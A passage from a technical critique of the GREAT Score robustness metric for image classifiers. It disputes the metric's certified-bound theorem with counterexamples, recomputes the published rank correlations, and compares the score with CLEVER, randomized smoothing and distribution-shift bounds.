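They report that the resulting ranking is consistent with the attack-based one from TrustLLM, a benchmark of language models' trustworthiness, and that the evaluation is 5 to 8 times faster than traditional techniques. Larger models didn't always do better than smaller ones, and all eight models did worse on robustness and privacy than in the other areas. A 2024 NeurIPS version of *GRE Score* already reported these findings for eight models, so the models are probably from 2024 or earlier, and their scores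 are weak evidence about current ones.

An evaluator needs to interpret refusals as cautiously as Gemini's blocked requests. A model that refuses everything would have a large refusal margin on every harmful request, so the evaluator would also have to check that it still answers harmless ones.

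## Whether the margin score is a certified bound

Li, Chen and Ho present the GREAT Score as a guarantee as well as an indicator. Their first theorem covers any classifier whose inputs and confidences are numbers between 0 and 1, and any generator $G$ that turns standard normal noise $z$ into images. With $g$ for the score of a single image, Li and colleagues claim that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[g(G(z))\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[\Delta_{\min}(G(z))\big].$$

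The left side is the GREAT Score and the right side is global robustness over the generated images, measured in $L_2$. If the claim were true, a score of 0.5 would prove that the smallest successful perturbation has an average length of at least 0.5, whatever the attack. The paper also makes the stronger claim that each generated image's score is a certified radius for that image.

Both claims are false. The proof contains two errors, and simple counterexamples show that the theorem doesn't hold without further assumptions. This analysis doesn't come from a published review or critique, so readers may want to check it. Each step takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

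### The proof

The proof starts from a result by Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Let $c$ be the predicted class, and let $L_j$ be a Lipschitz constant for the lead over class $j$, $f_c-f_j$, as the image changes. Then no perturbation shorter than

$$\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can change the prediction. Weng and colleagues built a robustness score called CLEVER on this result, with $L_j$ estimated from the classifier's gradients.

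Li and colleagues want to avoid estimating $L_j$, so they look for a constant that holds for every classifier. They get it from a lemma about smoothing. Take any function $h$ with values between 0 and 1, however jagged, and average it over Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$H(u)=\mathbb{E}\big[h(u+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The slope of $H$ in the direction of a unit vector $v$ is $\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot\varepsilon)\,h(u+\varepsilon)]/\sigma^2$. Since $h$ is at most 1 and the average absolute value of $v\cdot\varepsilon$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the slope is at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, which is about 0.80 for $\sigma=1$.

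The last step combines the two results. Write $m(x)$ for the confidence margin, with negative values set to zero. Li and colleagues apply the lemma to $m(G(z))$ and conclude that for any perturbation $\delta$ of the image,

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[m(G(z)+\delta)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[m(G(z))\big]-\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

The right side stays positive as long as $\delta$ is shorter than the GREAT Score, which is $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ times the mean margin. They infer that no minimal perturbation can be shorter than the score.

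Weng and colleagues' result and the smoothing lemma are both sound. The errors are in the way the proof combines them.

### Noise in latent space

The noise in this proof is the latent vector. Applied correctly, the lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[m(G(z+u))\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_z\big[m(G(z))\big]-\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\|u\|_2 ,$$

where the shift $u$ is inside the generator. The proof replaces $G(z+u)$ with $G(z)+\delta$, which is a different operation. Shifting the latent vector produces another image that the generator can make, whereas adding $\delta$ usually doesn't. The average over latent vectors gives no information about how the classifier treats images outside the generator's range.

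For example, suppose an input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the generator is $G(z)=0.5+0.01\tanh z$. Since $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, every generated input lies between 0.49 and 0.51. All of these inputs belong to class A. The classifier has a confidence of 1 in class A for inputs of 0.45 or more, and a confidence of 1 in class B for inputs below 0.45.

The classifier labels every generated input correctly with complete confidence, so its GREAT Score is 1.253, the maximum. But an attacker can change the answer by lowering the input by only 0.04 to 0.06. The average is 0.05, so the "certified" bound is 25 times too high. It even exceeds the width of the input range.

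Shifting $z$ in this example never changes the margin, which is consistent with the lemma. But lowering every input by 0.07 reduces the mean margin from 1 to 0, whereas under the proof's inequality it could drop by at most 0.056.

Replacing the sudden jump at 0.45 with a steep, smooth curve would give practically the same numbers. The example also works with inputs from two classes. If a second group of inputs near 0.40 belongs to class B, the classifier gets both groups right, the score is still 1.253, and the average minimal perturbation is still 0.05.

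### One perturbation for every image

Even if the inequality held for changes to the image, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the inequality concerns one perturbation $\delta$ added to every image, whereas an attacker chooses a separate perturbation for each. If the mean margin is still positive after adding $\delta$ to every image, the classifier still gets some of them right, but it might misclassify each of those under a perturbation chosen for that image.

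To see this error without the previous one, suppose the generator returns its latent number unchanged, so that a shift in latent space is the same shift of the input. (This ignores the limit of 0 to 1 on inputs.) The right answer is always A. The classifier answers A with complete confidence, except in gaps 0.001 wide, one every 0.1, where it answers B.

About 1% of inputs fall into a gap, so the mean margin is 0.99 and the score is 1.24. Shifting all inputs by the same amount moves some into gaps and others out, so about 99% of the answers are still right. But every input is within 0.05 of a gap, and the average minimal perturbation is about 0.025, which makes the score 50 times too high.

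Li and colleagues end the proof by concluding that every minimal perturbation is at least as long as the average score, which also conflicts with their own definitions. Under those definitions, a misclassified image has a minimal perturbation of zero, so the conclusion is false for any classifier that has a positive average score and makes some errors.

### Rescaling the logits

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number has the same effect as changing the temperature. No prediction changes, so the minimal perturbations can't change either. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 1 in the logits:

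| Logits multiplied by | Softmax margin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 1.25 |

Li and colleagues report a similar jump on CIFAR-10, where one classifier's score rises from 0.124 with the sigmoid to 1.116 after they change the output function and tune its temperature.

Two different numbers can both be lower bounds on the same quantity, so the jump alone doesn't refute the theorem. But if every version were a valid bound, an evaluator could always choose the temperature that gives the highest one. As the temperature approaches zero, the softmax margin approaches 1 on every correctly classified image, and the score approaches 1.253 times the accuracy. The theorem would then guarantee

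$$\Omega(f)\;\ge\;1.253\times\text{accuracy}$$

for every classifier, including those that nobody has trained to resist attacks.

Published results on real images contradict this. RobustBench's standard CIFAR-10 model, with its accuracy of 94.78%, would need an average minimal perturbation of at least 1.19, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero with perturbations no larger than 0.5. The theorem also applies to natural images because it puts no conditions on the generator, which could use $z$ to pick a test image at random.

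Shah and colleagues split the GREAT Score by class and kept the claim that each image's score is certified. They suggest passing a model in a fairness audit only if its worst class scores above some threshold. A seller could meet many such thresholds by multiplying the model's logits by ten before the audit, which would not make the model any harder to attack.

### Comparing scores with attacks

Li and colleagues checked their claim against the CW attack. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, they picked 20 generated images at random, and each image's score was below the length of the perturbation that the attack found. For all 17 classifiers, they also compared averages over 500 images, and each classifier's average score was below its average perturbation length. The table gives four of the 17.

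| Classifier | GREAT Score | Calibrated score | CW distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First on RobustBench | 0.507 | 1.216 | 1.859 |
| Highest GREAT Score | 0.583 | 1.206 | 1.332 |
| Smallest gap after calibration | 0.152 | 1.040 | 1.097 |
| Lowest GREAT Score | 0.112 | 0.909 | 1.095 |

They say these comparisons verify the bound, but a score can be below the attack's upper bound and still above the true minimum. The sample of 20 images is also small. If the score exceeded the attack's result on 14% of all images, a sample of that size would still contain no such image about 5% of the time.

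The comparison of averages was very unlikely to fail. For 12 of the 17 classifiers, the mean distortion is above 1.253, the maximum possible score. For the other five, the score could exceed the distortion only if the mean margin were at least 0.86, but the highest mean margin among all 17, before calibration, is 0.47.

Li and colleagues also plot the share of images whose score exceeds each perturbation size, next to AutoAttack's robust accuracy. They describe their curve as an attack-proof guarantee and suggest that the gap between the curves could indicate undiscovered adversarial examples. Without a valid proof of the guarantee, the gap is not evidence that such examples exist.

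The score is probably below the minimal perturbation for most images on these classifiers, but for a reason unrelated to the proof. The GREAT Score multiplies the margin by 1.253, which is the same as dividing it by 0.80, so it is Weng and colleagues' formula with a Lipschitz constant of 0.80 for every classifier. The bound holds if the margin shrinks by no more than 0.80 per unit of distance. All 17 classifiers were trained to resist attacks, which makes their confidences change slowly. Each classifier's mean margin divided by its mean CW distortion is at most about 0.35 per unit.

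Networks without such training would be a much better test, because they can be both confident and fragile. Li and colleagues left them out by selecting only models with non-zero robust accuracy on RobustBench.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked such a network. It was a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with an accuracy of 72.6%, and they don't mention any defence. CW attacks aimed at the runner-up class produced perturbations with an average length of 0.101. The average minimal perturbation on the same images can't be longer, since an attacker who is free to choose the class can always choose the runner-up.

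At a low temperature, this network's GREAT Score would be about $1.253\times0.726=0.91$, nine times the length the attack needed (assuming pixel values from 0 to 1, or another range of the same width). At any temperature, the score would be below 0.101 only if the mean margin were below about 0.08, which would be surprisingly small for a classifier that is right almost three times in four.

One small network from 2018 can't establish a typical value for CIFAR-10. But the result agrees with the complete failure of RobustBench's standard model at 0.5, and the same attack needed an average of only 0.206 on a 121-layer ImageNet network.

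### Estimating the slope instead

The obvious fix is to measure how quickly each classifier's margin can shrink, and CLEVER attempts this. It samples random points near an image, computes the margin's gradient at each, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. The score is the margin divided by that slope.

CLEVER doesn't give a certified radius because it only estimates the slope, as Li and colleagues point out. But an estimate made on the classifier itself is still more informative than a fixed value of 0.80 for every classifier.

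Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that the estimate can be badly wrong. In his example, a staircase function rounds each input value to one of a few hundred levels before it reaches a fragile network. The images look the same and the network is about as easy to fool as before, but its output is constant between the steps. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every random point, and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust.

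Goodfellow's objection to CLEVER was that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". CLEVER's theory requires a Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which do have one, and made them so narrow that random points almost never land on them. The problem can also arise unintentionally, when a sigmoid inside the network becomes so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Such effects are called gradient masking, and they are also a common reason why attacks overestimate robustness.

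In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is meant for people with access to the network's internals. It uses logits, which avoids flat regions caused by a final sigmoid or softmax, and it samples many points, which helps it find gradients outside small flat areas. For networks with a known rounding step, they proposed using backward pass differentiable approximation, in which the network still receives the rounded image but the gradient is calculated as if rounding changed nothing.

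They tested this on the 121-layer ImageNet network with 100 images. The table shows the average CLEVER scores when the target is the runner-up class.

| Step added before the network | CLEVER score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.142 |
| Colours reduced from 8 bits to 3 | 0.102 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 |

Neither step raised the score, so the technique prevented the false improvement that Goodfellow had described. But it works only if the evaluator knows about the rounding step, and Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in that case. His concern about unnoticed masking still stands, as does his point about estimates.

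The GREAT Score uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't distort it. A fine staircase would barely change the score, which is correct because it barely changes the network's robustness. But the score also contains no information about slope. An auditor with black-box access can't compute CLEVER, which needs gradients.

### Smoothing the classifier's input

The smoothing lemma does give a real certificate if the noise goes into the image. For a base classifier $f$ and noise with standard deviation $s$ in every pixel, define a smoothed classifier by

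$$F_k(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f_k(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,s^2I).$$

Its prediction is the class with the highest average confidence over noisy copies of the image. According to the lemma, each average confidence changes by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/s$ per unit of distance. The margin $M$ between two of them can then shrink at most twice as fast, so the prediction is safe against every perturbation shorter than

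$$s\,\sqrt{\pi/8}\;M\;\approx\;0.63\,s\,M .$$

This radius can be doubled, because the lemma's derivation also works for functions with values between −1 and 1. Applying the lemma directly to the difference between the two confidences gives a radius of $s\sqrt{\pi/2}\,M$, or about $1.25\,sM$.

With $s=1$, this is the formula for the score of a single image. The formula is therefore a valid certificate for a classifier that averages its confidences over pixel noise with a standard deviation of 1. Pixel values only range from 0 to 1, so noise that strong would hide nearly everything in a CIFAR-10 image.

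Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a better radius. Their smoothed classifier takes a vote, choosing the class that $f$ predicts most often on noisy copies. If the leading class wins with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the prediction can't change within

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

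With two classes, the radius $R$ is $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. To prove the bound, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that loses votes fastest as the image moves. This worst-case classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation $\delta$, and its share of votes for the leading class falls from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\|\delta\|/s)$. That share stays above one half until $\|\delta\|$ reaches $R$. The worst case also shows that no larger radius can be certified from the two probabilities alone.

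The next table compares the three radii for two classes, with $M=p_A-p_B$. All of them are multiples of $s$.

| Margin | Lemma, each confidence separately | Lemma, difference | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| 0.98 | 0.61 | 1.23 | 2.33 |

All three radii apply to the smoothed classifier and give no guarantee for the base classifier. In the example with the narrow gaps, about 99% of noisy copies get the answer A when $s=0.5$, so the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of about $0.5\times2.33=1.16$. The base classifier's answer still changes within 0.05, because of gaps that are too narrow to affect the vote.

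More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues got 67% accuracy with $s=0.25$ and certified 49% of images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5. With $s=1$, accuracy was 44%, and they certified 12% of images at a radius of 3.

An auditor could combine this method with a generator by computing a certified radius for each generated image and averaging the radii, counting misclassified images as zero. Apart from sampling error, that average would be a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's global robustness over the generated images. Computing it requires no gradients and no assumptions about the base classifier.

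Randomized smoothing needs many more queries, because nobody can compute a neural network's vote probabilities exactly. Suppose the auditor sends 1,000 noisy copies of an image and every copy gets the same answer. At 99.9% confidence, this shows only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, so the certified radius can't exceed about $2.46\,s$. Testing 500 images this way takes 500,000 queries, or roughly one to five hours at the speeds Li and colleagues report for the GREAT Score.

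The certified radii could still be small if the developers never trained the model on noisy images, because large radii require a base classifier that works well under noise. A hospital that wanted the guarantee would also have to use the smoothed version, which classifies many noisy copies of every scan.

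## Agreement with attack-based rankings, and calibration

Even without a valid guarantee, the GREAT Score could still rank classifiers correctly, which is mainly what a buyer choosing between two of them needs. Li and colleagues tested this on 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers. They compared the ranking by GREAT Score on 500 generated images with two attack-based rankings: RobustBench's, which uses natural test images, and their own from running AutoAttack on the same generated images. They report rank correlations of 0.66 with RobustBench and 0.37 with AutoAttack, which rise to 0.90 and 0.69 after a tuning step they call calibration.

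RobustBench can overstate robustness, since its figures are upper bounds. Croce and colleagues encourage outsiders to submit attacks stronger than AutoAttack, especially where an automatic flag indicates that a result may be unreliable. They exclude from the benchmark classifiers that use randomness, run an optimisation loop for each input, or have gradients that are mostly zero. So a good correlation with RobustBench is evidence about ordinary networks trained to resist attacks, but provides little evidence about other defences.

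### The 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers

The next table gives rank correlations recalculated from each classifier's published results. "Raw" means before calibration. Clean accuracy, as listed by RobustBench, is the share of unaltered natural test images that a classifier labels correctly.

| Classifiers ranked by | Correlation with RobustBench | Correlation with AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
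| Calibrated GREAT Score | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Mean CW distortion, generated images | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| AutoAttack, generated images | 0.73 | – |
| Raw GREAT Score | 0.62 | 0.32 |

The calibrated figures match the ones Li and colleagues report, but the raw ones don't. Their scores on generated images give 0.62 and 0.32, but the paper reports 0.66 and 0.37. The appendix scores for 500 natural test images give exactly the reported 0.6618, so they probably used the wrong column. The difference is small, but the headline figure for a method based on generated images seems to come from natural ones.

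With a correlation of 0.62, a classifier's places in the two rankings typically differ by about 4.3 out of 17 (root mean square). The difference is 2.2 places for the calibrated score and about 7 for a random order. The raw score therefore contains some information about the RobustBench order, but a buyer couldn't rely on it to choose between classifiers with neighbouring ranks.

Much of the disagreement comes from three classifiers that one research group trained with additional images from outside the ten classes. The raw score ranks them 1st, 2nd and 4th, while RobustBench ranks them 7th, 13th and 5th. Without them, the raw correlation rises from 0.62 to 0.81. Their training may have produced larger confidence margins for the same amount of robustness. A score that doesn't measure how fast the margin shrinks would tend to overrate such classifiers.

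The large effect of one group also shows that 17 classifiers are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A rough 95% interval for the raw correlation is 0.2 to 0.85, and even that assumes the classifiers are independent, although 11 of them come from four papers.

### Five ImageNet classifiers

For ImageNet, the text of Li and colleagues' paper gives a correlation of 0.8 between the GREAT Score and RobustBench, while the caption of the results table gives 0.9. The scores in the table settle it:

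| Classifier | RobustBench accuracy | Rank | GREAT Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 1 | 0.504 | 1 |
| ResNet-50, transfer study | 34.96% | 2 | 0.443 | 3 |
| ResNet-50, robustness library | 29.22% | 3 | 0.449 | 2 |
| ResNet-50, fast training | 26.24% | 4 | 0.273 | 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 25.32% | 5 | 0.275 | 4 |

Four classifiers are one place off, so $\sum d^2=4$ and the correlation is $1-24/120=0.8$. The correlation between AutoAttack on the generated images and RobustBench is 0.6, as the text states. The caption gives 0.872, which is impossible for five classifiers without ties. The caption's 0.9 may be the correlation between the GREAT Score and AutoAttack on generated images, which is also 0.9.

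Li and colleagues describe the rank correlation of 0.8 as "almost perfect ranking alignment". With five models, however, 8 of the 120 possible orderings would score at least that high, so a random ordering would do as well one time in 15. The two lowest scores differ by only 0.002, so a different result on one image out of 500 could have raised the correlation to 0.9.

The norm is a bigger problem. The GREAT Score is supposed to bound $L_2$ perturbations, but RobustBench has no $L_2$ ranking for ImageNet, so Li and colleagues used the $L_\infty$ ranking, whose classifiers were built to resist $L_\infty$ attacks. In that ranking, an attack can change each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in an image by at most 4/255. A perturbation that changes every number by that much has an $L_2$ length of about 6.1, nearly five times the highest score the method can give. Classifiers that resist one kind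 of perturbation often resist the other to some extent, so the comparison has some value, but it doesn't test the claim about $L_2$.

### How calibration works

The temperature can affect which of two classifiers has the higher mean margin. Suppose there are two classes and two test images. A steady classifier gets both right with a logit lead of 1. An uneven one gets the first right with a lead of 6 and the second wrong. With softmax, their mean margins are:

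| Temperature | Steady classifier | Uneven classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

At a high temperature, large leads count for much more than small ones. At a low temperature, every correct answer counts almost equally, so the score approaches a multiple of plain accuracy. Calibration means picking the temperature at which the resulting order looks most like an order obtained by attack. Li and colleagues do it as follows:

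1. Run the CW attack on every generated image for every classifier, and average the lengths of the perturbations it finds.
2. Compute all the GREAT Scores at each temperature between 0 and 2, in steps of 0.00001.
3. Keep the temperature at which the scores and the CW distortions have the highest rank correlation.

All 17 classifiers share one temperature. Calibration therefore can't correct for a particular classifier whose logits are on an unusual scale.

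On the published figures, calibration raises the correlation with the CW distortions from 0.38 to 0.76. Surprisingly, the calibrated scores correlate more strongly with RobustBench (0.90) than with the distortions they were tuned to match, and more strongly than those distortions correlate with RobustBench (0.75). This could happen if errors from the short CW runs hid some of the true order, but there was also a second choice to make, which probably favoured RobustBench.

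### Choosing the output layer

Besides the temperature, Li and colleagues tried four ways of turning logits into confidences. For each, they give the best correlations they achieved:

| Output layer | With RobustBench | With AutoAttack on generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.50 | −0.53 |
| Sigmoid after softmax | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Softmax after sigmoid | 0.90 | 0.69 |

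For the last row, they applied the sigmoid to the logits, and then a softmax with a temperature to the outputs. This gave the best result, so they made it their default.

The same 17 classifiers, on the same images, rank in nearly the RobustBench order or in something closer to the reverse, depending on which formula is applied to the network's outputs. The theory gives no reason to prefer one formula, since Li and colleagues' theorem, if it were valid, would apply equally to all four. They had to choose by looking at attack-based rankings of the classifiers they were trying to rank, and the comparison they publish is with RobustBench and AutoAttack, not with the CW distortions. If they used that comparison to choose, then 0.90 measures how well the method can be fitted to RobustBench rather than how well it predicts RobustBench.

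It is unclear how much the fitting inflates the figure. The choice of four layers and 200,000 temperatures gives much less freedom than those numbers suggest, because neighbouring temperatures nearly always give the same order. A simple check would be to choose the layer and temperature on 12 of the classifiers, rank the other five, and repeat with different splits, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

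On ImageNet, plain softmax without calibration reached an agreement of 0.8 with the attack-based ranking. On CIFAR-10, it was the worst of the four layers even with a tuned temperature. An auditor who chose softmax for CIFAR-10 because it worked well on ImageNet would have ranked the classifiers in roughly reverse order.

The negative values are odd. As the temperature approaches zero, "softmax" and "softmax after sigmoid" should both rank the classifiers by accuracy on the generated images, because the sigmoid never changes which class is highest. With either layer, a search that starts near zero should therefore find a correlation with the CW distortions at least as high as that of accuracy. For plain softmax to end at −0.50 against RobustBench, given the 0.75 correlation between the distortions and RobustBench, the correlation between accuracy on the generated images and the distortions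 could be at most about 0.19. That is possible but would be surprising. Perhaps the softmax search missed the low temperatures, or the table contains something other than the best values.

### Calibrated scores are close to accuracy

The size of the calibrated scores shows that the successful layer did end up at a low temperature. The sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so with ten classes the largest possible margin after the softmax is

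$$\frac{e^{1/T}-1}{e^{1/T}+9}.$$

The highest calibrated score, 1.216, corresponds to a mean margin of 0.970. Reaching that margin requires a temperature of about 0.17 or lower, even if the sigmoid outputs 1 for the right class and 0 for the others on every image.

Nine of the 17 classifiers have calibrated scores between 1.199 and 1.216, or 96% to 97% of the maximum. A score can't exceed 1.253 times the classifier's accuracy, so all nine must be right on at least about 96% of the generated images, and hardly any of their correct answers can have a small margin. Their calibrated scores are therefore close to a count of correct answers. Only 0.017 separates 1st place from 9th, a difference that seven images could account for. Margins still matter for the weaker classifiers, since the lowest calibrated score is 0.909, only 73% of the maximum.

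The improvement from 0.62 to 0.90 could therefore partly result from giving the margins less weight, so it may not show that calibration recovers information about robustness from the margins.

### Clean accuracy as a baseline

If a calibrated score behaves somewhat like accuracy, we should check how well accuracy alone ranks the classifiers. Neither Li and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues report this, but Croce and colleagues list clean accuracy for every classifier involved. The rank correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.863 on the 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers and exactly 1 on the five ImageNet classifiers.

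The raw GREAT Score does worse than clean accuracy on both datasets, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.8. It also correlates more strongly with clean accuracy (0.78) than with the robust accuracy it is meant to predict. A partial correlation, which measures how much two rankings still agree after controlling for a third, can show what the score adds to clean accuracy. After controlling for clean accuracy, the raw score's correlation with RobustBench is −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero for 17 classifiers.

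The calibrated score does better, with a partial correlation of 0.70. It also matches AutoAttack on generated images more closely than clean accuracy does (0.69 against 0.49). If these figures held up on classifiers that weren't used in the tuning, they would be good evidence that margins provide information that accuracy doesn't. But the calibrated score was tuned to match attack-based rankings of these same classifiers, which gives it an advantage over clean accuracy in this comparison.

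The baseline uses the listed accuracies on natural test images, which an auditor without data doesn't have. Accuracy on the same 500 generated images would be a fairer baseline, and Li and colleagues already had the predictions needed to calculate it.

Clean accuracy predicts robustness only among classifiers already trained to be robust. RobustBench's undefended CIFAR-10 model would come second out of 18 by clean accuracy and last by robust accuracy. Adding it lowers the baseline correlation from 0.86 to 0.60. On ImageNet, adding the undefended ResNet-50 lowers it from 1 to 0.14. A good robustness score should rank these models low, which would be a clear advantage over accuracy. But Li and colleagues left such models out, so their comparison doesn't show whether the GREAT Score does this.

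Clean accuracy isn't a dependable baseline for predicting robust accuracy, even among robust models. The correlation between the two is 0.84 for the ten leading CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench's $L_2$ list, but only 0.38 for the ten leading models in its $L_\infty$ list.

### Calibration without attacks

Shah and colleagues propose calibrating against clean accuracy to avoid running the CW attack. They choose the temperature at which the scores rank the classifiers most similarly to their published clean accuracies, searching from 0.01 to 10 in coarse steps and then in finer steps around the best value. This needs only stored logits. They report a correlation with RobustBench of 0.871 on CIFAR-10 (temperature 2.70) and 1.000 on ImageNet (temperature 0.10).

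Shah and colleagues justify this by saying that more robust models tend to have higher clean accuracy within the same family of defences. They call this relationship well established and cite a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their introduction cites the same paper for "a fundamental tension" between robustness and accuracy. The baseline shows that the relationship holds for the classifiers they tested, but the cited paper doesn't support it. They acknowledge that it may fail across very different architectures.

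The procedure also gains little over the baseline. It tunes a score to imitate clean accuracy, but clean accuracy alone already reaches 0.863 and 1.000, and an improvement of 0.008 on 17 classifiers is negligible. Anyone able to carry out this calibration already has the clean accuracies, and could rank the classifiers by those instead of using the score.

As the temperature approaches zero, each classifier's calibrated score approaches 1.253 times its clean accuracy. On ImageNet, at a temperature of 0.10, the five scores are already between 85% and 93% of that limit.

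The published CIFAR-10 numbers are inconsistent. Shah and colleagues list 17 scores calibrated at a temperature of 2.70, and the rank correlation of these scores with RobustBench is about 0.52, not the reported 0.871. Their uncalibrated scores do better, at 0.66. One classifier ranks 4th on the calibrated scores but 16th on RobustBench. The calibrated scores also agree less well with clean accuracy (0.71) than the uncalibrated ones do (0.83), even though the temperature search was supposed to maximise that agreement and the uncalibrated temperature of 1 was well inside its range. The listed scores, the temperature and the reported correlation can't all be right, and until someone finds the error, the 0.871 shouldn't carry much weight.

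Shah and colleagues' uncalibrated results are more useful, because they are a partial replication by a separate team. Their scores rank the 17 classifiers in the same order as Li and colleagues' scores on natural test images, so they also give 0.662. Since Shah and colleagues also appear to have used natural images, this confirms the arithmetic of the margin score but not its performance on generated images. On ImageNet, they got 0.9 without calibration, while Li and colleagues got 0.8. The two orders differ only in the closest pair of classifiers, which a single image could have swapped.

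### Newer models

The 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers date from 2021 or earlier. The one that led RobustBench's $L_2$ ranking in Li and colleagues' comparison is fourth in a later list by Croce and colleagues, whose newest entries are from 2024. The leaders there are:

| Place | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-70-16, trained with diffusion-generated images (2023) | 95.54% | 84.97% |
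| 2 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse, a change made after training (2024) | 95.51% | 84.33% |
| 3 | WideResNet-28-10, trained with diffusion-generated images (2023) | 95.16% | 83.68% |
| 4 | Best of the 17 (2021) | 95.74% | 82.32% |

The 17 models hold places 4 to 20, and only the undefended model ranks below them. The sample is therefore nearly complete for the list of $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, and the three newer models at the top are only 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points ahead. Adding those three raises the clean-accuracy baseline slightly, to 0.91 for all 20.

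The ImageNet list has changed much more. The best of the five classifiers that both teams tested has a robust accuracy of 38.14%, while the leader has 59.68%. The five rank 24th, 25th, 27th, 28th and 29th among 29 robust models. All five are residual networks, an older design, while the top of the list consists mostly of Swin transformers and ConvNeXt networks. These newer networks may well produce logits on a different scale, and the GREAT Score is sensitive to that scale.

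The longer ImageNet list would be a much better test than the original five. An evaluator could fix the output layer and temperature in advance, generate one set of images, and score all 29 robust models plus the undefended one. Scoring would be quick, and the attack-based accuracies are already published.

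## How results on generated images differ from results on natural images

Even a perfect robustness measure would give different results on different images. When Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on generated CIFAR-10 images, all 17 classifiers had higher robust accuracy than RobustBench reports for natural images, by 4.9 to 14.2 percentage points (10.8 on average). A hospital cares about robustness on natural scans, so an auditor who tests on generated ones needs to know roughly how much the results can differ.

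### A limit on the difference

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved that a classifier's global robustness on two distributions can't differ by more than the distance between the distributions. They were studying when training on generated images improves robustness on natural ones, but the theorem also applies to testing.

The distance they use is called the conditional Wasserstein distance. To find it for dogs, match natural dog pictures with generated ones so that the average $L_2$ distance within the pairs is as small as possible. Then do the same for every other class and average the results, weighting each class by how common it is:

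$$W(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\inf_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim J}\,\|x-x'\|_2\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of natural images, $Q$ is the distribution of generated ones, and $J$ runs over all the ways of matching the two within class $y$. Wrong labels increase the distance, because a generated cat with the label "dog" has to be matched with a natural dog. If each class has the same frequency in both distributions, then for every classifier $f$,

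$$|\Omega_P(f)-\Omega_Q(f)|\;\le\;W(P,Q).$$

The proof is short. Suppose the best matching pairs a natural dog $x$ with a generated dog $x'$. An attacker who starts from $x$ can first turn it into $x'$ and then add the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier on $x'$. The smallest perturbation of $x$ can't be longer than this detour, so

$$\Delta_{\min}(x)\le\|x-x'\|_2+\Delta_{\min}(x').$$

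Averaging over all pairs gives $\Omega_P\le W+\Omega_Q$, and swapping the roles of $x$ and $x'$ gives the other half.

For example, suppose inputs are single numbers and there is one class. The natural inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the generator produces 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, all equally often. The best matching moves each input by 0.5, so $W=0.5$. A classifier that misclassifies inputs below 0 has a global robustness of 2 on the natural inputs and 2.5 on the generated ones, which is the largest difference the theorem allows. A second classifier misclassifies inputs below 0 and above 5. Its minimal perturbations are 1, 2 and 2 on the natural inputs and 1.5, 2.5 and 1.5 on the generated ones, so its global robustness is 1.67 on the natural inputs and 1.83 on the generated ones. The generator overstates the first classifier's robustness by 0.5 but the second's by only 0.17. If two classifiers were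 closer in robustness, such uneven errors could reverse their ranking.

No tighter limit is possible if only the distance $W$ is known. Sehwag and colleagues show this by moving every image part of the way towards its nearest misclassified image, which lowers robustness by exactly the distance moved. A real generator is unlikely to make precisely that error, so the actual difference will usually be smaller than $W$.

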